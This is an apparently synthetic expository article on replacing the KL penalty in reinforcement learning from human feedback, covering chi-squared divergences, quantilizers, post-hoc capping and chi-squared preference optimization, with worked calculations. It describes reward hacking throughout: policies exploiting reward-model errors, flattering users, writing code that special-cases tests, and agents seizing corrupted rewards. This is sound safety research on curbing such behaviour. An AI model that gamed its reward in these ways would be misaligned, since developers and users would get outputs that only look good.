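# Replacing the KL penalty: stronger divergences and pessimistic imitation in reinforcement learning

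## How a policy can stay close in KL and still favor rare behavior

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule gives each action a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-reward actions more likely. The system's *policy*, π, gives the probability π(a|x) that it takes action a in situation x. For a language model, x is the prompt and a is usually the whole response.

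Developers rarely have a reward that measures exactly what they care about. For language models, they usually build one from human judgments, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses. Annotators then compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

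That score is a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true reward. Developers fit it to a limited set of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about responses unlike the ones the annotators saw. Training hard to raise the score tends to make the model produce such responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) describes the resulting *overoptimization*, in which the model's true quality falls while its score under the reward model keeps rising.

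The standard safeguard is to penalize the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, π_ref, normally the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is nearly always the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Its critics argue that it is too weak against behavior the reference produces very rarely, and that the reference can itself be a poor guide to what a trustworthy person would do. Their replacements include hard caps on how much training may amplify any behavior, a steeper penalty (the chi-squared divergence), and imitators that assume the worst and ask for help when unsure.

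### The KL-regularized objective and its solution

The usual objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(x,a)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward, E_π is the average over responses that π produces, and β sets the price of departing from the reference. A large β leaves the policy almost where it began, and a small β lets it chase the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. The second reason would hold even with a perfect reward. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, the best policy without a penalty gives all its probability to the top-scoring response, or to the few that tie for first place.

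The objective has an exact solution. At the optimum, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another must leave the objective unchanged, so r(x,a) − β · ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] has to take the same value for every response. Solving for π gives

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · exp(r(x,a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. The solution therefore starts from the reference and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian updating: the reference is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the weight of evidence that the reward supplies. With β = 0.05, a reward of 1 counts as evidence of e²⁰ to one, or about 485 million to one. Few priors survive that.

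The normalizing constant cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt, so their odds under the solution equal their odds under the reference times exp(reward gap/β). If the rewards are equal, the odds do not change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, apply this to training against an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. For each prompt, the accepted answers all gain probability by the same factor at the KL optimum, so the share of wrong ones among them is exactly the same as in the reference for every positive β.

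The formula describes the optimum, but training may not reach it. Li and colleagues note that developers often use little or no KL penalty and update parameters shared across all prompts. They trained a small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one designated wrong answer per problem. Wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted probability before training. That share fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own accepted error. When the checker accepted the same error for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Training can therefore suppress an exploit better or worse than the KL solution would.

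### What the different measures charge

The relevant measures are all computed from the *density ratio*, π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), which is the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability (1 means no change).

- **KL divergence** is the average logarithm of the density ratio over what the trained policy does: E_π[ln(π/π_ref)]. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- **Chi-squared divergence** is half the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1, over what the reference does: ½ · E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²]. Some authors omit the half.
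- **The coverage coefficient**, C^π, is the average density ratio itself over what the trained policy does: E_π[π/π_ref]. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, so a limit on one is a limit on the other.
- **The maximum density ratio** is the largest ratio for any response to any prompt.

KL and the coverage coefficient are both averages over the trained policy's own behavior. If training multiplies the probability of some behavior by k, each occurrence of it contributes ln k to the KL average and k to the coverage average. When k goes from a thousand to a million, the contribution to KL doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8, while the contribution to the coverage coefficient grows a thousandfold.

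KL never exceeds the logarithm of the coverage coefficient, which never exceeds the logarithm of the maximum density ratio. A policy with a small coverage coefficient therefore always has a small KL divergence. But a policy with a small KL divergence can still have a large coverage coefficient, and the rest of the argument relies on this fact.

Huang and colleagues take the coverage coefficient from the theory of learning from fixed data, where it measures how accurate a reward model fitted to the reference's responses will be on another policy's responses. For example, if the reference produces a behavior once in a million responses, the chance that a sample of 100,000 responses contains even one instance is under 10%. Annotators will probably never have judged the behavior, so the reward model's score for it is a guess based on other cases.

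### A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance

Take exactly such a behavior, with reference probability 0.000001, and suppose that training raises it to 50% while everything else shrinks in proportion. (Shrinking everything else in proportion is the cheapest way to do it, so the prices below are minimum prices.)

The policy produces the behavior with probability 0.5 and the reference policy with probability 0.000001, so the density ratio is 500,000 for the behavior and about 0.5 for everything else. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of this ratio over the policy's outputs, which gives ½ × ln 500,000 + ½ × ln 0.5 ≈ ½ × 13.12 − ½ × 0.69 ≈ 6.2 nats. The coverage coefficient averages the ratio itself, which gives ½ × 500,000 + ½ × 0.5 ≈ 250,000.

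Now turn the question round and ask how common the behavior can become if each measure may not exceed 10.

| Measure | Value when the behavior reaches 50% | Highest probability under a limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 6.2 nats | 76% |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 125,000 | 0.45% |
| Coverage coefficient | about 250,000 | 0.30% |
| Maximum density ratio | 500,000 | 0.001% |

A limit of 10 means something different in each row, so the last column doesn't rank the safeguards at equal strictness. A designer could choose a KL limit tight enough to hold this behavior to 0.45%, or a chi-squared limit loose enough to let it reach 76%. But a KL limit that tight would also forbid many ordinary changes. For instance, increasing a response's probability from 10% to 20% takes about 0.04 nats, slightly more than the 0.03 nats it takes to bring the one-in-a-million behavior up to 0.45%.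 Chi-squared penalizes the second change far more than the first, at about 10 compared with 0.06.

Some experiments do use limits of around 10 nats. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024), Cohen, Bengio and colleagues gave language-model agents total KL budgets of 10 and 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Always choosing the one-in-a-million behavior uses ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 nats, so a budget of 20 would not prevent it. KL looks smaller when developers report it per token, since 6.2 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.024 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to watch the total.

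Averaging over prompts also hides large changes. If the KL limit applies to the average over all prompts, a policy can stay the same on most of them and change a lot on a few. An average KL of 0.1 nats is enough to raise the probability of the rare behavior to 50% on about 1.6% of prompts.

KL can limit a policy's use of extremely improbable outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for token strings that a reward model would score highly, and found some with a log-probability near −1,340 under the reference model. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of over 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. But a behavior such as flattering the user, or writing code that special-cases the tests, can be expressed in countless different strings. Each string has a minute probability,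 but their total probability can still be one in a million or far higher.

KL is better than some alternatives. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved but ignores where it went, so raising a behavior's probability to 50% gives a distance of about 0.5 whether it began at one in a million or one in a trillion. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the flawed objective gain probability, even if the reference is flawless. KL at least grows with the behavior's rarity under the reference, and it is infinite if the policy might do something the reference would never do.

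### The same behavior under a penalty

The same calculation can be done for a KL penalty with a fixed β, which many training runs use instead of a limit. Suppose the rare behavior has proxy reward 1, everything else has reward 0, and β = 0.05.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the behavior's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Odds of one in a million become about 485 to 1, so the policy chooses the behavior 99.8% of the time.

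The chi-squared solution has a different form. The same argument about shifting a sliver of probability now requires r − β · π/π_ref to be equal across responses, which gives

π(a|x) = π_ref(a|x) · [1 + (r(x,a) − r̄(x))/β]

where r̄(x) is the reference's average reward on that prompt. (If the bracket would be negative for some response, the solution gives that response probability zero and adjusts the constant for the rest.) The multiplier is linear in the reward. Here it is 1 + 1/0.05 = 21, and the behavior ends at 0.0021%, about once in 48,000 responses.

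Huang and colleagues show that this contrast holds in general for rewards between 0 and R. A KL penalty can let the density ratio reach the order of exp(R/β), but adding a chi-squared term keeps the ratio within a constant factor of 1 + R/β. They build a preference-learning method whose guarantees rely on this bound.

The exponential also makes the KL solution sensitive to its settings. At β = 0.1 the behavior appears about 2% of the time, and halving β raises that to 99.8%. With the chi-squared penalty, the same change raises it from 0.0011% to 0.0021%. At β = 0.05, the behavior needs a proxy reward of 0.69 for the KL policy to choose it half the time, and about 25,000 for the chi-squared policy to do the same. A reward model is much more likely to be wrong by 0.69 than by 25,000, so the steeper chi-squared penalty gives more protection against reward errors.

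### Rare behavior that is worth having

Each divergence depends only on the two policies, so raising a behavior's probability from one in a million to 50% gives a KL divergence of 6.2 nats whether the behavior is an exploit of the reward model or a correct proof that the reference almost never finds. Suppose a prompt has one of each, each with probability one in a million under the reference, and the proxy reward gives 1 to both. At β = 0.05, the KL solution chooses each just under half the time, while the chi-squared solution chooses each about 0.002% of the time.

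Developers use reinforcement learning in large part to make rare, good behavior more common. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose training data are full of common mistakes. Its developers want to bias it toward high-quality code, which may be rare in those data. A large KL penalty suppresses that shift along with the exploits. Lowering β allows both again, because the proxy reward is the only term in the objective that could distinguish them, and in this case it does not.

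### A weak charge and a mistaken reference

Two separate things can go wrong with a KL penalty, and a remedy for one can leave the other in place.

One problem is that KL only weakly penalizes making rare behavior more common, which would matter even if the reference were exactly the policy the designers trust. A trusted policy can do something terrible one time in a million, and a KL penalty may let training make it routine. Kwa and colleagues consider proxy rewards whose errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare. They prove that some policy then earns arbitrarily high average proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, and that such policies can be no better than the reference in true utility.

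In a made-up example, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² under the reference, so an error above a million occurs once in a trillion responses. If a policy raises the frequency of such responses to one in 100,000, they alone contribute at least 10 to the average proxy reward, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats. Getting the same contribution from larger, rarer errors takes even less KL divergence, whereas the chi-squared divergence stays at about 50. Chi-squared is not a complete answer either, because if the probability falls off as 1/t^1.5, the chi-squared divergence also shrinks toward zero as the errors get larger, even though the required density ratio keeps growing.

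How often this happens in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also prove, in a model where true utility has no upper limit, that lowering β can raise it without limit if the reward errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. However, they doubt that independence holds in practice and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. Even without a heavy tail, the problem in the one-in-a-million example arises if the reward modestly overrates the rare behavior and β is small enough.

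The other problem is a mistaken reference. Designers typically trust the policy of human demonstrators, but the reference is a model trained to predict them. This training makes KL(trusted‖reference) small, so the model gives decent probability to what the demonstrators do. But it barely penalizes the model for giving a small probability to actions they would never take. If the model gives one such action a one-in-a-million chance, this adds only about a millionth of a nat to the divergence, which is too little for ordinary evaluations to detect.

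Reinforcement learning can exploit that error. The policy can take the action half the time and still be only 6.2 nats from the reference, while its KL divergence from the demonstrators is infinite. Cohen and colleagues make the general point that KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a policy and the demonstrators can both be close to the reference while the policy is infinitely far from the demonstrators. They also prove that, for an idealized Bayesian imitator, more demonstration data does very little to reduce the gap in novel situations.

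A steeper divergence reduces the damage from a mistaken reference but doesn't correct the mistake. In the penalty example, the forbidden action would occur 0.002% of the time instead of 99.8%. That is probably good enough if the action is a slightly rude reply. But a system that produces millions of responses would still take the action dozens of times, so if it must never happen, the only solution is a reference that gives it zero probability.

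## Quantilization: a fixed cap on how much any behavior is amplified

The simplest way to keep training from making a rare behavior common is to limit the density ratio itself. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that does this in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. She was concerned about agents that maximize an objective when its designers have left out something important. MIRI's 2015 announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's *quantilizer* still uses the flawed objective, but only to choose among things the reference policy already does.

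### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer has one setting, a fraction q. For a given prompt, it works in three steps:

1. Rank all possible responses by proxy reward, best first.
2. Go down the list, adding up the responses' probabilities under the reference, until the total reaches q.
3. Discard the rest, and sample from what remains in proportion to the reference probabilities.

Suppose q is 10% and the three highest-scoring responses have reference probabilities of 4%, 5% and 11%. The quantilizer keeps all of the first two, which total 9%, and one percentage point of the third. Dividing by 10% gives the three responses probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, and every other response gets zero. When q is 100%, the quantilizer is the same as the reference. As q shrinks toward zero, it ends up choosing only the highest-scoring response that the reference ever produces.

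For a language model, a designer can get the same kind of cap by sampling. The designer draws 1,000 responses from the reference and picks one at random from the ten that score highest. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no response can become more than 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 times as likely as before. Best-of-N sampling is similar, but always takes the highest-scoring draw. Quantilizing this way requires generating 1,000 responses per answer, and it is less clear how to train a network to do the same in one pass. In a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, a proponent of risk-averse AI calls this an open problem.

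### The cap and what follows from it

The quantilizer divides the probability of every response it keeps whole by q. The response at the cut gets less than that, and the discarded ones get nothing. So for every response,

π(a|x) ≤ π_ref(a|x)/q

Now let c(x,a) be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c and adding up over all responses gives

E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_ref[c]

The designers don't have to know what the cost is, because the argument holds for any nonnegative cost. MIRI gives the example that choosing from the top 10% has an average cost at most 10 times that of following the reference, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. If the cost is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of catastrophe. When that probability is one in a million under the reference and q is 1%, the bound is one in ten thousand. The probability reaches this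 bound only if every catastrophic response scores in the top 1%, and it is zero if they all score below the cut.

No looser cap gives the same guarantee, because when the cost is 1 for a single response and 0 for all others, the cost bound is exactly the cap on that response's density ratio.

The quantilizer also earns the highest average proxy reward of any policy under the cap, which limits the probability of each response to π_ref(a|x)/q. If a policy puts some probability on a low-scoring response while a higher-scoring one is still below its limit, moving probability to the higher-scoring one raises the average reward. The best policy therefore gives responses their maximum probability, starting with the highest-scoring, until it has assigned all its probability. This happens when those responses have a combined reference probability of q, so the best policy is the quantilizer.

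A 1% quantilizer multiplies the probability of each behavior it keeps by 100, so its KL divergence from the reference is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A KL limit of the same size would let the one-in-a-million behavior reach a probability of 38%, whereas the quantilizer caps it at 0.01%.

The cap also limits the effect of the heavy-tailed reward errors that Kwa and colleagues worry about. If the cost of a response is the amount by which the proxy reward overrates it, the quantilizer's average true reward is at least its average proxy reward minus 1/q times the average overrating under the reference. In the earlier 1/t² example, a cap of 100 means that errors above a million can add at most 0.0002 to the average proxy reward, rather than 10. The cap also limits the gain in the 1/t^1.5 case, where a chi-squared limit does not.

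### When the proxy misses benefits as well as harms

The guarantee is weaker if the proxy reward leaves out good things too. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the demonstrators' behavior. If the hidden part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can be as high as c, the guarantee drops by a further (1−q)c/q. With no upper limit, it disappears. (If the hidden part has a floor but no ceiling, either plain imitation or plain maximization has the better guarantee.)

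Large benefits and harms can cancel out under the reference but not under the quantilizer. Suppose half of the demonstrators' actions carry a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden harm of 1,000, so that they average to zero. If the harmful actions score slightly higher on the proxy, the quantilizer picks only those and does 1,000 of harm every time. The cost bound still holds, but the average cost under the reference is already 500, so the bound is 50,000, which is too loose to be useful. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, which do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

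### Caps multiply over many steps

An agent makes many choices in a row, as does a language model producing a response token by token. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so if a policy may multiply the probability of each action by up to M, it can make a sequence of T steps up to M^T times as likely.

If the reference makes twenty yes-or-no decisions by flipping a coin for each, any particular sequence of answers has a probability of about one in a million. A cap of 2 at each step still lets the policy raise the probability of each answer in that sequence from one half to 1, so it can produce the sequence every time, even if the result is a disaster.

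Even a cap of 1.1 per token permits a factor of about 39 billion over a 256-token response. To keep the whole response within a factor of 100 with equal per-token caps, a designer would have to set each at about 1.018, so that a token with a probability of 50% could rise only to 50.9%. A single cap on the whole trajectory is much less restrictive, because the policy can use the entire factor of 100 on the few tokens where it matters. KL is easier to handle than ratio caps, which multiply across tokens. As Cohen and colleagues note, the KL divergence over an agent's lifetime is the expected sum of the divergences at each step.

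Capping each step at M is enough in one case, when the decisions are independent and the total harm is a sum of separate harms, each caused by one decision alone. The expected total harm is then at most M times the reference's. Computer code doesn't fit this case, because lines that are harmless individually can form a dangerous program.

### Experiments with quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test on a grid of 25 squares. One square displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, while one, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9. The agent explored the grid, picked a random square whose displayed reward was above a threshold, and stayed there. This is a variant of quantilization with a uniform reference and a reward threshold in place of q.

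Q-learning, a standard algorithm that maximizes the displayed reward, settled on the corrupt square and averaged at most 0.03 in true reward. With four goal squares, the quantilizing agent averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold, which is about what a random pick among four good squares and a bad one would give. With a single goal square, its average ranged from 0.38 down to 0.05. Results varied widely between runs because an agent that picked the corrupt square was stuck with it.

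The method therefore helps when good high-scoring options outnumber bad ones. Everitt and colleagues warn that this condition can fail if the agent samples among whole policies, because many high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt square. For a language model, the top 1% of responses could be thousands of phrasings of the same exploit.

Carey tried quantilization on harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the reference. He ranked the demonstrations by a deliberately flawed proxy reward and trained a network to imitate the top fraction. He compared this network with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. The tasks were Mountain Car, in which a car has to get out of a valley quickly; Hopper, in which a one-legged robot has to move forward without falling; and Video Pinball, in which the true reward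 is the game score minus a penalty for an unwanted trick.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the reinforcement learning agent did | Quantilizer compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, about the same at larger q |
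| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

The quantilizers beat the reinforcement learning agents on true reward in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. Carey's abstract states more broadly that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which included imitation. The theory doesn't explain why the quantilizers did best against imitation in Hopper, since its guarantee held only in Video Pinball, the one task in which the hidden part of the reward was never positive. In Hopper, however, the people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the proxy was useful for picking out good demonstrations.

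These experiments provide little evidence about the cost bound. Carey points out that the trained networks only approximate a quantilizer. In Hopper, the network used the average predicted movement at each joint instead of sampling, and a deterministic policy doesn't respect a cap on the density ratio. The experiments do support the more modest idea that imitating the best-scoring demonstrations avoids the worst exploits.

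### Capping a policy after training

A designer can also train a policy by any method and apply a cap afterwards. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a safe policy with a track record and an untested optimized policy. For each action, it takes the smaller of the optimized policy's probability and M times the safe policy's probability, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising M moves the resulting policy from nearly the safe one to nearly the optimized one.

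Suppose the optimized policy chooses the one-in-a-million behavior half the time. With M = 100, clipping cuts that to 0.01%, while everything else keeps its combined 50%. Rescaling roughly doubles both, so the behavior ends at 0.02%. Its final density ratio is about 200, so the finished policy can exceed the cap M. The designer can implement this by drawing responses from the optimized policy and randomly rejecting some of the over-amplified ones. This discards about half the draws in this example but requires no retraining.

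Prinster and colleagues' main contribution is a way to choose the cap M. The user sets the highest tolerable rate of violations, and the method estimates the rate under each cap by reweighting outcomes already observed under the safe policy. They start with the strictest cap and loosen it only as long as every cap along the way meets the limit with a margin for error. Taking the loosest cap that looks safe would favor caps whose estimated risk happens to be too low. They prove that their procedure keeps the expected loss within the user's limit with a finite amount of data, if losses are bounded, the environment doesn't change and the procedure meets a stability condition.

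They tested the cap in active learning, where a system chooses which data to collect, and in the design of biological molecules. Moderate caps sometimes improved the designs because the system spent fewer evaluations on infeasible ones. A third experiment, on medical question answering, used the calibration method without the cap, so it isn't evidence about capping a language model's responses. The approach needs a measurable loss, and a few hundred observations can't certify a violation rate as low as one in ten thousand. Taylor's bound applies even to costs that nobody has measured, but it doesn't show how to choose q.

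### PPO's clipping limits something else

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, also clips a probability ratio, often to between 0.8 and 1.2, to keep individual updates stable. But its ratio compares the new policy with the one that collected the latest batch of data. The comparison restarts with each batch, so the changes compound. Even if every update stayed within a factor of 1.2, a one-in-a-million behavior could reach 50% after 72 updates. Clipping also only removes the incentive to push the ratio past these limits, so the ratio can still exceed them. Carey used PPO to train the Hopper agent that fell over.

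### The price of a cap

A cap, like the divergences, restricts good behavior as much as bad. A response with reference probability p can reach at most p/q, so a quantilizer can't reliably choose anything rarer than q, however good it is. At q = 1%, a correct proof that the reference produces once in a million attempts can appear at most once in 10,000. Producing it every time would require lowering q to one in a million, which would raise the bound on every cost to a million times the reference's. Updating the reference during training would help, but the bound would then be relative to the new reference instead of the original.

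Long tasks make this worse. If a task takes ten decisions and the reference gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. With a cap of 100 on the whole trajectory, the new policy can complete it at most 10% of the time. For a task with twenty such decisions, the same cap limits success to 0.01%. A cap of 2 on each step would allow perfect performance on both tasks, but it would also let the policy take the disastrous sequence of twenty decisions every time.

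A cap also does little about bad behavior that is already more common than q. If the reference flatters the user in 2% of its responses and the reward model gives flattery higher scores, a 1% quantilizer may flatter the user every time. Raising q to 50% would limit flattery to 4% of responses, but it would also prevent any good behavior from becoming more than twice as common.

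## Chi-squared preference optimization

Quantilization puts a hard cap on the density ratio. Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), a training method for language models, instead uses the chi-squared penalty to discourage large ratios. Huang and colleagues published it in 2024 and revised the paper in 2025.

χPO learns from a fixed set of human comparisons between responses. In that setting overoptimization might be unavoidable, because the comparisons may contain too little information about unusual responses for any algorithm to do well. Huang and colleagues argue that much of the problem lies in the algorithms, which rely on the learned reward more than the data justify. Their remedy changes one line of a popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO).

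### How DPO works

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does the work of reward modeling and reinforcement learning in a single step. It takes the solution to the KL-regularized objective and rearranges it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,a) = β · ln[π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)] + β · ln Z(x)

Any policy that assigns nonzero probability to each of the reference policy's responses is therefore optimal under the KL penalty for some reward function. This reward is β times the logarithm of the density ratio between the policy and the reference, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

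DPO also needs a model of how annotators choose. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers response a to response b with probability σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so the constant cancels. DPO then adjusts the policy until its implied reward gaps fit the annotators' choices as closely as possible, by maximizing the sum over all comparisons of

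ln σ(β · ln z₊ − β · ln z₋)

where z₊ is the density ratio of the preferred response and z₋ that of the rejected one.

This avoids training a separate reward model and sampling new responses during training. But the result is still the KL-optimal policy for a learned reward, so a modest error in that reward can have an exponential effect.

### The changed line

χPO replaces ln z in this formula with

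φ(z) = z + ln z

Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 73% of the time, which implies a reward gap of 1, and β is 0.05. To fit this, DPO has to make the preferred response's density ratio e²⁰ (about 485 million) times the rejected response's. With χPO, the two values of φ have to differ by 20. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, the preferred one only has to become 18 times as likely. If the preferred response keeps its reference probability, the rejected one has to become about 180 million times less likely. So training can still suppress a response almost as sharply as under DPO, but it is much harder to amplify one.

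The new function comes from the penalty. Suppose the penalty is β times the average of f(z) under the reference, for some convex function f. By the same argument that gave the KL solution, r − β · f′(z) must be the same for every response at the optimum. For KL, f′(z) is ln z plus a constant, and for chi-squared it is z minus a constant. Adding the two penalties gives z + ln z, up to a constant.

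Chi-squared alone would give φ(z) = z. The best policy under that penalty can give a low-scoring response a probability of exactly zero, and any lower reward would also give zero. DPO's rearrangement then fails because the reward can't be worked out from the policy's probabilities. Adding the logarithm solves this because it falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero, so the best policy gives every response a nonzero probability. Huang and colleagues show that the KL term can have any weight above 0 and up to 1 without changing their guarantee.

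For rewards between 0 and R, the chi-squared term still limits the density ratio to about 1 + R/β, instead of the exp(R/β) possible under KL alone, and the KL term keeps the ratio above roughly exp(−R/β). In the earlier example, with a proxy reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the one-in-a-million behavior becomes 18 times as common under the combined penalty, compared with 21 times under chi-squared alone.

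χPO also clips the implied reward gaps, treating any gap above 2R as 2R and any gap below −2R as −2R. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, no true gap exceeds 1, so an implied gap of 2 already overstates the difference. Clipping removes the incentive to widen it further.

The linear term can cause numerical problems. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* that adding chi-squared regularization to their method can make it unstable. A likely reason is that a response's density ratio, z, is a product over its tokens. If training raises the log-probability of a 100-token response by 0.5 per token, ln z is 50, but z is about 5 × 10²¹.

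### Why chi-squared is the right size of penalty

The coverage coefficient indicates how far a reward model's accuracy on the reference's responses carries over to another policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality makes this precise:

average error under π ≤ √C^π × root-mean-square error under π_ref

Suppose the learned reward is too high by 10 on a one-in-a-million behavior and exact everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.01. A policy that produces the behavior half the time has a coverage coefficient of about 250,000, whose square root is 500. The bound is therefore 500 × 0.01 = 5, which equals this policy's average error.

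A chi-squared penalty grows with the same coefficient, so it is largest where the learned reward may be most wrong. At β = 0.05, it lowers this policy's score by about 6,250, far more than the 5 by which the learned reward is too high. A KL penalty lowers the score by only 0.31, so the policy still looks excellent.

The same cancellation works for every policy. If ε is the root-mean-square error under the reference and D is the policy's chi-squared divergence, then C^π is 1 + 2D. The reward can therefore overestimate the policy's value by about ε · √(1 + 2D), while the penalty subtracts β · D. Because the overestimate grows with the square root of D and the penalty grows linearly, the overestimate minus the penalty is at most ε + ε²/(2β). With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the bound is 0.011, however far the policy moves from the reference.

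χPO never computes this penalized score. But Huang and colleagues prove that whatever policy the training produces is the exact optimum of the penalized objective for the reward that the policy itself implies, so the argument still applies.

The chi-squared penalty is a form of pessimism. A more literal version would judge each policy by the least favorable reward function that fits the comparisons, but earlier algorithms of this kind are impractical for large language models. The penalty has a similar effect because it lowers each policy's estimated reward to allow for error that the data can't rule out.

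### The guarantee

Let J(π) be a policy's average true reward, π̂ the policy that χPO learns from n comparisons, and π* any policy to compare it with. Huang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V · e^(2R) · √(C^π* · L/n) + β · C^π* + V² · e^(4R) · L/(β · n)

Here L is ln(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and V is the largest implied reward gap for any of these policies. The first term is ordinary statistical error. The second is the *bias*, which measures how much the penalty counts against a good policy for differing from the reference. The last is the *overoptimization error*, which grows when β is too small. With the best β for a given π*, the bound reduces to its first term.

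The only coverage coefficient in the bound is that of π*, the policy χPO is compared with, a property called *single-policy concentrability*. The bound holds for every π* at once, so with enough data χPO does nearly as well as the best policy that the reference covers well. The reference is one possible π*, with a coefficient of 1.

DPO's guarantee depends instead on *all-policy concentrability*, the largest coverage coefficient of any policy that training could have produced, including ones nobody would want. A policy that always chooses a one-in-a-million behavior has a coefficient of a million. The number of comparisons required is proportional to the coefficient, so DPO's bound could require half a million times as much data as χPO's to compete with a policy whose coefficient is 2.

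### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and that both responses in each comparison come from the reference. It also assumes that the policy class is *realizable*, meaning it contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the combined penalty. For a language model, this means some setting of the weights produces exactly that policy.

The limit V on implied rewards may seem circular, because it already keeps the density ratio of every policy in the class from going much above V/β, and limiting the ratio was the aim. Huang and colleagues reply that the limit does not exclude the optimal policy under χPO's penalty, which meets it with V = 2R. The same restriction on ratios may exclude the optimal policy for DPO, since the KL optimum can have a ratio of exp(R/β).

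They also analyze a version that doesn't need V. It fits a reward model first, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning with a chi-squared penalty. The penalty's density ratio uses π_ref + ηπ in place of π_ref, so it can't exceed 1/η. Their theorem allows η up to β/(8R), so with R = 1 and β = 0.05 the cap could be as low as 160, well above the ratio of about 21 that the optimal policy might reach. This version needs extra prompts, but they don't need labels.

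The factor e^(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, annotators choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the reward gap is 5 and 99.995% of the time when it is 10, so distinguishing the two gaps takes many comparisons. For a given accuracy, the number of comparisons in the bound grows with e^(4R), so going from R = 1 to R = 2 multiplies it by at least e^4, or about 55.

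The best β depends on the unknown coverage coefficient of the policy one hopes to match. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n works for every such policy, but the bound on the loss then grows with the coefficient rather than its square root, which makes the bound ten times larger for a coefficient of 100. Huang and colleagues show that in some cases a single β can achieve the better rate for every policy one might hope to match, but they don't know how to find it from data.

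The theorem also can't predict how well a real model will do. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, which makes L about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. The effective variety of such networks is probably much smaller, but the theorem doesn't measure it. The theorem is useful for showing which coverage coefficient matters.

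### An example with four answers

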